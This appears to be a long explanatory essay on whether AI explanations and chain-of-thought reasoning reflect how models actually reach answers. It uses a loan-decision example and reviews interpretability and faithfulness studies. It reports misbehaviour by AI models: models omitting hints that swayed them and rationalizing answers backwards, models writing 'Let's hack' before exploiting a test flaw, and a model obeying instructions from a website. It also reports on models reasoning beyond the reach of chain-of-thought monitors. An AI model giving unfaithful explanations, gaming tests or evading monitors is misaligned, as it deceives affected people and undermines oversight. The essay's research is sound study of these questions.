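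Part of the disagreement is about when two explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if a network has backups, both parts may be able to run the algorithm, and both explanations may be correct. Explanations that name different algorithms for the same units are a more serious problem.

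Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that one way of dividing up the computation is the network's own. Each forward pass does have one complete record, the list of every value, which they accept as a trivial explanation. Shortening that list requires choices. The swap test can distinguish networks A and B because their records differ, but it may not give a reason to choose between two summaries of the same record.

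McCracken and colleagues argue that different networks learn the same general method for modular addition, but this doesn't settle whether a single network has a single explanation, which is the question Méloux and colleagues ask. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That would satisfy many engineers, but an applicant who wants to know whether savings counted can rely on the answer only if the explanations that pass the tests agree on it.

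### Networks built to be easier to read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the computation itself. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

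The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit becomes active at any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the type of closing quote. To check their circuits, Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average value and found that the circuit still did its task. The model did the task much worse when they removed only the circuit's nodes.

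Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to past outputs, because the explanation predicted a mistake that a sensible account of how to close brackets would not.

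*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look for the same circuits in larger models. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day of work, even though they had picked ones that looked simple. They also think more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

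Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They find it unclear whether current methods are suited to failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims.

There are few figures for how much of a leading model these methods explain. Attribution graphs gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The share of the model's computation that anyone has explained could be much smaller.

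## A language model's account of why it answered as it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But they had also traced the calculation with an attribution graph, which showed a quite different method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel routes. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit from something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

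Claude's account is partly right, since the second route combines the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carrying, and the account leaves out the approximate route.

This is probably because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Schoolbooks and worked solutions explain addition by carrying, so a model trained to predict human text learns to write about carrying. Training also adjusted the weights that do the adding, but any method that produced the right number would have worked. Nothing in this training compares the explanation with the calculation, so the model would probably have given the same explanation if it had looked up the whole sum in a table.

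A language model that has read thousands of lenders' letters will tend to explain a loan recommendation by citing income and savings, whatever led to the recommendation.

We can't tell from one sum in one model from 2024 how often this happens, and tracing a calculation takes a few hours of work even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Most tests of self-explanations (what a model writes when asked why it gave an answer) therefore compare the explanation with the model's behaviour.

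### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different answer. Both loan networks refuse the applicant with scores of 0.5 for income and 0.4 for savings, and the smallest change that would have led to approval is an income score of 0.6. Telling the applicant that two perfect scores would have led to approval is true but hardly helps, and telling them that an income score of 0.52 would have been enough is false, because both networks would still have refused the loan.

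In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models for both faults. Each model used two to four facts to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every possible combination of values for those facts, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers collected a model's prediction for every case, so they knew where its answers changed. They then asked the model to edit each case so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and submitted the edited case in a new conversation to check whether the model's prediction changed.

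Without further instructions, the models' edits nearly always flipped their predictions but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. When it had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest one in the dataset (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. On average across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest possible.

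When asked for the smallest edit that would flip the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of edits that flipped it fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest edit 14.9% of the time.

These failures don't seem to come from unstable predictions or bad arithmetic. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Models trained to reason at length picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time, but they were no better at finding the smallest edit.

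A more likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while working on house prices. The samples often mentioned some other model's decision boundary, but none mentioned what DeepSeek-R1 itself would answer. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

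The models were at least consistent when they could make large edits. But in other settings, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that models often made predictions that disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

### Whether an explanation settles the output

Most self-explanations don't specify an edit to the input. For example, a model that screens card payments might write that it flagged one because the amount was high and the shop was far from the cardholder's home. In the sufficiency test described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues would have the model invent other payments that fit this explanation and judge each separately. If the model flags some large, distant payments and lets others through, its explanation has left something out. The explanations in their experiments generally did leave something out, and the sufficiency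 scores were only weakly related to how uncertain the model's outputs were.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that they could predict the best and worst scores from the network's internal values at the last token. A company that can read those values might be able to spot some bad explanations without running the whole test.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, set a more modest test, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two facts. One of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five language models acting as observers then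 predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. To test whether the gains depended on self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family, even when the other model was stronger.

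This is evidence that a model's explanation contains a little information that an outsider doesn't have. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from outside models that knew only the case and the answer. The outside explanations therefore provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of a self-explanation's usefulness seems to come from a sensible guess about why any model would give that answer. *Mind the Gap*, which tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, similarly found that self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but didn't fully match how the models reached their answers.

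Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The principle was a reasonable justification for the first answer, but it evidently didn't determine that answer.

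On the income task, explanations misled observers more often when the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had little effect. The researchers think this was mostly because the models had trouble describing how they used the important facts, rather than because they tended to conceal bias.

These results are compatible because the tests require different amounts of information. Suppose a language model decides as the loan networks do, and explains a refusal for scores of 0.5 and 0.4 by writing that neither score was high enough. An observer who had assumed that the model averages the two scores will now make better predictions, for instance that an applicant with 0.8 and 0.1 gets a loan. But the explanation fails the sufficiency test because it doesn't give the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.62 would be high enough. For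 the same reason, the applicant can't use it to find the smallest change that would get the loan, which is to raise the 0.5 to 0.6.

None of these tests examines the steps the model took to reach its answer. Someone who believed Claude's claim that it carries the 1 could predict its answer to every sum it gets right, even if Claude adds some other way, because carrying also gives the right answer.

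### Training models to describe themselves

Since ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, some researchers have tried to reward it directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability tools to find the answers to three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They asked what kinds of input activate an internal feature, how the output changes if someone replaces an internal value, and how it changes if someone removes part of the input. They then trained a copy of the model, and several other models, to give these answers. For the first kind of question, a language model scored how closely each new description matched a reference description:

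| Model that writes the descriptions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, after training | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after training | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training (better of two versions) | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without training | 40.1 |

Training made a big difference, and the copy described Llama-3.1-8B better than a Qwen model of the same size or a much larger Llama did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that others can't use as well. But two closely related models described it just as well as the copy did, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

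The experiment's design helps explain this. The researchers gave each model a feature as a list of numbers inserted at its input layer. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B already has layers that work with such numbers, whereas Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama use lists of a different length and first had to learn a translation. When the researchers trained the translation for the larger Llama in advance, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1, so much of its disadvantage came from the difference in format.

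Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even genuine privileged access wouldn't be enough to show introspection. For introspection in a strong sense, they require that the report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and that the model represent those states as its own rather than merely use them. Every output of a language model depends on its internal states, but nobody thinks that a model introspects when it labels a film review as positive. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value exceeded a threshold could often be right without representing that value as a state of its own.

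Singh and colleagues used these conditions to re-examine earlier experiments. In one, models seemed able to sort sentences by a property of their own internal values, but simple classifiers did at least as well using only the input. When Singh's group redefined the property to be unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance. In another experiment, Anthropic's models could sometimes report that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal values. Singh's group couldn't test those models, but four open models often reported an insertion when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards the concept. The open models may have been detecting something unusual rather than a change to their internal values.

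This is a strong objection to the claim that models monitor themselves, but a loan applicant needs only a report that is accurate because it depends on whatever produced the decision. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call this dependence grounding. They trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which of two washing machines to buy. Each character cared to different degrees about five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers set these preferences at random and never described them in the training text. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much each attribute mattered to a character.

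Early in training, Qwen's choices already matched the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports hardly matched its choices, with a correlation of 0.25. Later in training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Claude's training text contained the schoolbook explanation of addition, but no text could have described Qwen's random preferences, so Qwen must have learned them from the choices.

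The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in the accuracy of their reports. In the more accurate models, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the less accurate models. This supports grounding, but only for simple preferences and large models. Smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices without learning to report them, and two of them tended to give reports that contradicted their choices.

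Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar link in models they had trained on explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint. The explanations it was trained on described its original behaviour, but the training slightly changed how it answered. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. A model that only imitated its training examples would have matched the old behaviour. The effect disappeared if the researchers didn't also train the model to keep its answers close to the originals. Swapping internal values also tended to shift the answer and the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89.

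Sarkar argued that a model's explanation can't reflect the process behind its answer because the model has no access to that process, and *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the same reason for doubting self-explanations. These experiments show that the claim doesn't hold in general, because a model can learn, at least in narrow tasks, to give reports that share internal causes with its decisions. They don't show that a chatbot's explanation of a loan recommendation shares internal causes with the recommendation.

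Several experiments found no privileged access. Barez and colleagues, in their review of interpretability research, describe one in which models had to guess sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They guessed their own no better than they guessed other models'. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it gave the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

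Another approach is to train a model so that its descriptions and its behaviour agree. By the standard in *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model that writes that it refuses requests involving discrimination should refuse them. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports that training made explanations agree better with the parts of the input that influenced the decision, most of all when the same trained model produced both the explanation and the decision. Such training could also make an explanation true by changing the decisions. A lender might welcome that if it wanted the described policy, but the change wouldn't help an applicant whom the old model had refused.

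### When people explain their choices

People also explain their actions with sensible reasons that were not the causes. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by qualities such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

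Nisbett and Wilson also discussed experiments in which outside observers only read or heard about the situation the participants had been in. The observers named much the same influences as the participants did, and both groups were often wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying shared beliefs about what usually causes what. Swapping a model's own explanation for an outsider's is a similar test, and outsiders again did nearly as well.

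Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out that position may not have influenced the choice directly. If shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the one they had seen most recently, the order of inspection affected their choice, and a shopper could truthfully deny choosing a pair because it was on the right. Others had objected as early as 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson generalised too far, since people can often report accurately how they solved an ordinary problem.

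The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech and receives what is seen on the right, so experimenters could control what the speaking half knew. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The speaking half of his brain hadn't seen the snow, and P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

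This resembles Sarkar's picture of a language model, in which the explainer sees the output but not what led to it. But the evidence comes from a handful of patients with damaged brains, and researchers still disagree about how completely the operation separates the two halves of the brain. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two such patients could indicate, in words or with either hand, whether an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and where. Gazzaniga's group replied that one half may pass hints to the other, for instance through small movements.

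In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 healthy participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in about 13% of these trials, or about 26% counting those who later said they had noticed. The others explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found no clear difference in confidence or detail between these explanations and those for real choices.

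The effect, known as choice blindness, extends beyond faces. In a supermarket test, 180 shoppers noticed fewer than a third of the swaps between jams or teas. In a survey of 160 people on moral questions, 69% accepted at least one of two statements that the researchers had secretly reversed.

Choice blindness shows that people can invent reasons that sound no worse than their usual ones, but not that their usual reasons are false. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, an interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. They could apparently recall much more about their choices than they reported when simply asked why.

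### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and three co-authors used such findings in 2019 to argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Their argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* runs roughly as follows:

1. People often can't report what caused their decisions.
2. Society still accepts the reasons that judges, doctors and officials give, and doesn't ask for an account of their brains.
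3. A system that does the same work should meet the same standard.
4. So explanations of its decisions don't have to describe its inner workings.

By this standard, GPT-5.2's principle about active measures would still be a bad explanation, because it gives people false expectations about the next case. Claude's account of carrying the 1 might be acceptable, because it doesn't mislead anyone about the answers.

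*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al.) defends a stricter standard for the reasoning that language models write. It gives three reasons why the comparison with people fails, all of which also apply to accounts written after an answer.

In important matters, others can check a person's account against separate evidence, such as official documents and professional licences. People often accept a model's account without any such check. This is a fair criticism of how companies use language models, but it doesn't show that models need a higher standard than people. In some ways, a model is easier to question than a person. A lender can submit the same application to a model a hundred times with one fact changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier versions.

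Their second reply is that people don't normally receive training to separate what they think from what they say, whereas training can teach a model to pursue an aim without mentioning it, even if its developers never intended this. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because officials and managers learn which reasons their superiors and the public will accept, and some become very good at giving them. But developers who reward a model for convincing explanations may be adjusting it thousands of times in whatever direction makes its explanations more pleasing, which nobody can do to a loan officer's brain. They therefore have more reason to check for a gap between the explanation and the decision.

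Third, it would be wrong, and often illegal, to inspect people's thoughts at will with brain recordings or lie detectors, but nothing similar forbids inspecting a model's internal values. This is the best of the three replies because it undermines the step from the second premise to the third. Society accepts a judge's stated reasons partly because it has no decent way to get better evidence. That justification doesn't apply where better evidence is available with reasonable effort. At present the effort is often too great, since tracing even a short prompt takes hours.

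The second premise also understates the standard for people. When a rejected job applicant sues for discrimination, the court may examine how the employer treated similar applicants, and it can decide that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. A lender that held its language model to this standard would resubmit a refused application with only the applicant's district changed and check whether the model still recommended refusal.

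## Reasoning that a model writes before its answer

A lender can also have a language model write out its reasoning before making a recommendation. This chain of thought is harder to judge than an explanation written after the answer, because the written steps are among the inputs to the recommendation. The steps may help produce it, or they may only justify a recommendation the model had reached before it started writing.

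Suppose the model writes, for the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, "Savings are 0.3. Income is 0.5 higher. The total is 0.8, so approve." If somebody changes "0.5" to "0.1" and lets the model continue, it may write a total of 0.4 and refuse. The model is then using the written number as network A uses its surplus unit. If it still writes 0.8, it probably got that total some other way, perhaps by network B's steps, without using the written surplus.

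Training affects whether a model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal the inference or to justify the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish ordinary chatbots prompted to think step by step from reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. Training pushes a chatbot's steps to look helpful, as it does the rest of its output. For a reasoning model, developers mainly reward the final answer, so training favours whatever text helps the model get there, whether or not it explains the answer to a reader.

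### Hints that the text leaves out

The first experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which they had reordered the multiple-choice options so that the correct one always came in the same place, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models then often chose that position on questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

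In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, rewording it and inserting mistakes. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by asking them the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option or a formatting tag containing the answer. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer.

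Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so Chen's two figures are not typical of reasoning models in general. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

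Young also searched for keywords and found that the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the replies that followed did so in only about 28.6%. He thinks the models suppress the acknowledgment. A more ordinary explanation is that a reply is usually a short summary of the case for the answer and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who receives only the reply often won't see the acknowledgment.

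Hint tests show that the text leaves something out, but not how the model got its answer. In one case, researchers at Anthropic also traced how the model got its answer. They gave it a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8 and the final result as 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the trace showed that the model had started from the suggested 4, worked backwards to 0.8 (4 divided by 5), and then presented the 0.8 as a step towards the answer. This single case is rationalization in the full sense, because the text reverses the order of the inference.

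### Answers that researchers can read before the text

Nobody has to plant a hint for a model to have an answer ready. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to read the answers of five small Gemma and Qwen models before the models had written anything:

1. Give the model a question with two possible answers, in a prompt that ends "Let's think step by step:", and save its internal values at the final colon.
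2. Let the model reason and answer. Do this for 500 questions.
3. Average the saved values for the questions that it went on to answer "yes", and subtract the average for those it answered "no". The difference is a direction in the space of internal values.
4. For 500 new questions, predict "yes" or "no" from how closely the values at the colon line up with that direction.

A predictor of this kind is called a probe. Cox and colleagues scored it by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (the AUC), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, were:

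| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judge whether social behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was almost perfect on tasks where writing out reasoning barely helped. It was weakest on logical deduction, where writing helped most, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models.

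Predicting a model's answer early doesn't prove that the model has already decided. Anyone who knows an applicant's two scores can predict the loan decision before network A has calculated anything. Cox and colleagues therefore also changed the reasoning text. When they replaced it with three dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake and supported the opposite answer, every model switched on more than half of the questions about anachronisms. On that task, the models didn't need the reasoning but often followed it when it was wrong, so many of their early answers shouldn't be called "settled".

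Next they steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's yes-minus-no direction to the internal values at every token while the model wrote. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to it. The random pushes flipped up to about half the answers, as one would expect if they reduced the model to guessing. Pushes along the probe's direction flipped more answers for every model and task, with the clearest difference in the two largest models.

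The written reasoning changed along with the answer. Sometimes the model invented a premise. In one question about sport, it first stated something true and answered correctly, but after a push towards "yes" it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the wrong answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Harder pushes produced more text that failed in both ways.

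These results show that the direction affects the answer. They don't quite show that its value at the colon had already fixed the answer, because the steering continued the whole time the model was writing. The steering may have produced the false sentence about Messi, which may then have led to the wrong answer rather than justifying one already chosen. Steering only at the colon would be a better test. Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, and neither kind of steering changed many of its answers.

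Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined probes with hints. They asked three models each question with and without a hint, and kept only the reasoning texts that didn't mention the hint. Probes on a model's internal values before the first written word predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could judge after reading the whole text. Probes applied at the end of the text did better than GPT-5-nano. A stronger reader might close some of that gap, but it would still have only texts that were selected because they don't mention the hint.

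Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. For two of the models, the probes' accuracy started high, fell to near chance in the middle of the text, and rose to above 86% in every setting by the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the probes could recover the hint even when the model had rejected it, so finding the hint in the internal values doesn't show that the model acted on it.

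Some developers produce rationalizations on purpose, as training material. They give a model a question together with its answer and have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how strongly the known answer shapes the writing:

influence = average over tokens of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

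Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two words are equally likely to come next when the answer isn't in the model's input, H is 1 bit. If adding the answer makes one of them 90% likely, H falls to about 0.47 bits, so the influence on that word is 0.53.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words from the answer that appeared in the reasoning, but increased the answer's influence on the reasoning. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. A chain of thought that appears to reach its conclusion only in the last line may therefore be more influenced by that conclusion than one that states it early. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", reduced the influence.

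### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

If a model could always reach its answer silently, its written steps might always be for show. Korbak and colleagues argue that for hard tasks this is impossible:

1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can carry out only so many steps that depend on one another.
2. Within the network, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in the next pass.
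3. So any long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text.
4. Models learn from human writing and, by default, use words in roughly their ordinary senses.
5. So for hard enough tasks, people can read some of the reasoning that the model is using.

Comparing two scores is not such a task, since network A does it with a single hidden layer. A language model therefore need not write down how it got from 0.8 and 0.3 to an approval. The lender might instead ask what an applicant still owes on an old loan after 300 monthly payments, with a late fee that depends on each previous balance. The model needs each month's figure to calculate the next. Unless it finds a shortcut, it has to write down at least some of the figures, and an error in one will carry through to the later ones.

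Cox's results fit this argument. The probe did worst on the task where written reasoning improved accuracy the most, which suggests that the models worked out many of those answers while writing.

The argument shows only that some of the reasoning is in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write down the harmless part and keep the incriminating part in its internal values. A bias against a district is especially easy to keep there because it takes very little computation. In the lender's penalised network, it was a single subtraction of 0.3. A model that has to write out 300 balances to reach its answer could list them all correctly and still mark the applicant down for the district without mentioning it.

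Models may also write out reasoning they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity and trust it less because further training could remove it.

### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete texts as unfaithful. Many parts of a network contribute to an answer at once, and any readable account must omit most of them. A text that omits the hint may still be accurate about the rest.

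They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the texts were unfaithful by the hint test in every setting. Then they ran two other tests on the texts that had failed. In the first, they replaced the whole text with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% passed in many settings, and 60% passed in one. In the second, they adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn single steps of its reasoning, then checked whether its answer without any written reasoning changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the texts that they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

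Both tests measure whether the text, or the knowledge in it, affects the answer. Faithfulness requires more than this, because a rationalization can also affect the answer. The wrong reasoning that Cox and colleagues inserted affected the answers about anachronisms, even though it described nothing the model had done.

Zaman and Srivastava next tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They had the models write many texts for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* texts acknowledged the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this probability reached almost 0.9 for the Gemma model with 16 texts but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was a formatting tag or a pattern of black squares, extra texts hardly raised it. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

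The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is the chance of at least one mention in 16 texts, and an applicant gets only one explanation. If each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Lack of space also does not fully explain the omissions, since the texts that left out the hint in Chen's experiment were the longer ones.

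Their most interesting finding is that a hint can influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. Suppose the applicant's district leads a language model to write "this income looks unstable" instead of "this income looks steady", and that sentence then leads it to refuse. Changing the sentence would change the decision, so the sentence is part of the inference. But it is a bad explanation for the applicant, who will try to prove that the income is steady when the district swayed the judgement.

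Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the written steps are false or had no effect on the answer. But in these tests the hint is, by design, what changed the answer, so a text that omits it fails the completeness condition.

### Relying on the text

Barez and colleagues estimated how often researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. They used GPT-4o to classify the claims in excerpts from the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and ran to at least eight pages. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's actual computation. The share was 14 of 35 among medical papers, 14 of 37 for autonomous systems and 3 of 13 for law and finance. These figures are rough, because they rely on a language model's classification of excerpts and the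 last group is tiny, but the practice is common in fields where a wrong explanation can hurt someone.

Using a model's written reasoning as one piece of evidence is different from depending on it. Korbak and colleagues point to models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning catch more misbehaviour than those that see only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more.

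A factor's presence in the written reasoning is more informative than its absence. If the lender's model writes that people from a certain district tend to default, the lender has good reason to investigate, even if the rest of the text is padding. But the lender learns very little about whether the district affected the decision if the model mentions only income and savings.

### Reasoning without visible text

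Fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to an account of the report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

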